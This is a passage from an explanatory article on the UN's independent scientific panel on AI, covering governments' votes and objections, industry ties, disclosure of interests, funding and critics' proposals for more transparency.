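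Commercial ownership is less unusual, since chemical companies also controlled much of the knowledge that the ozone experts needed. Engineers from rival AI developers could work together on ways to isolate agents during tests without revealing how they train their models. However, they would have less to gain than the chemical companies, some of which could sell substitutes for the banned products, because stricter containment mostly adds expense and delay for AI developers.

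### Governments' positions

The General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 without a vote. The United States did not request one, although that same morning it requested a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted help to build capacity. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

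In February 2026 the United States requested a vote on the appointment of the panel's members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American delegate called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle strategically important technologies. The UN Panel cannot regulate anything, so this argument is stronger against the bodies that others want to create. The objection still matters because American companies build most of the leading models, and any role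 that depends on access to those models would need the US government's cooperation. Two American researchers serve on the panel despite their government's opposing vote.

Ukraine supported creating the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate saw a possible conflict of interest, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reasons for Paraguay's or Tunisia's vote.

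The panel's supporters also want different things from it. China asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue", and Iran said developing countries must be heard. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

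Some governments are considering other bodies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a technology stability board with his G7 counterparts in September 2026. The board would assess AI models, which the UN Panel cannot do. The declaration led by Finland and Norway that month called for an independent supervisory body, dpa-AFX reported.

### Independence and transparency

Governments cannot edit the UN Panel's findings, but independence from companies is harder to secure. Oweke counts four of the Panel's 40 members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The rules for the EU's scientific panel would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The four members give the UN Panel first-hand knowledge, but readers need to know when a finding affects a member's employer.

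IPBES faced similar criticism while preparing its report on pollinators. Axel Hochkirch and two colleagues objected in *Nature* in 2014 to the participation of authors from the pesticide makers Bayer and Syngenta. The IPCC had no formal conflict-of-interest policy for more than 20 years. It adopted one in 2011, after an outside review prompted partly by a mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

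The UN Panel's members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the *Preliminary Report* or the documents on the panel's organisation. The European Medicines Agency puts experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee that reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European agency's approach and want a standing committee that can exclude members from decisions in which they have an interest.

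The same critics want to know more about the panel's funding. The *Preliminary Report* names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. They recommend a common fund, so that nobody can link a government's money to a particular report. Their article discloses that Dignum served on the advisory body that first proposed the UN Panel, and that the website that published the article has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

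The panel's members write that they focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but they do not explain how they chose them. Tucker and colleagues think catastrophic risks receive too much space compared with the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis reflects the research interests of some prominent members. The report does cover deepfakes, child abuse material and mental health, so the dispute is about emphasis. If the panel published a list of the topics its members considered, with reasons for their choices, readers could judge the selection.

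Members' public campaigning makes such an explanation more important. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Bengio and Ressa both signed a call for binding international limits on AI in September 2025. Bengio then signed the October letter while he was co-chair. Members serve in a personal capacity and may express their opinions. But if the panel assessed the case for an international incident register, Bengio would be judging a proposal he had publicly supported. A rule that members do not assess proposals they have publicly supported would solve this problem.

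The press release for the panel's September brief repeated that UN officials neither direct the panel's scientific work nor approve its findings. This partly answers the criticism about political influence. The release did not mention members' declarations, donors' conditions or how the panel deals with dissent.

According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel and left its leaders to write their own. The members could therefore publish their method for choosing subjects and recording disagreements, as Britain asked, without waiting for another resolution. The funding arrangements would need help from member states and the UN secretariat.
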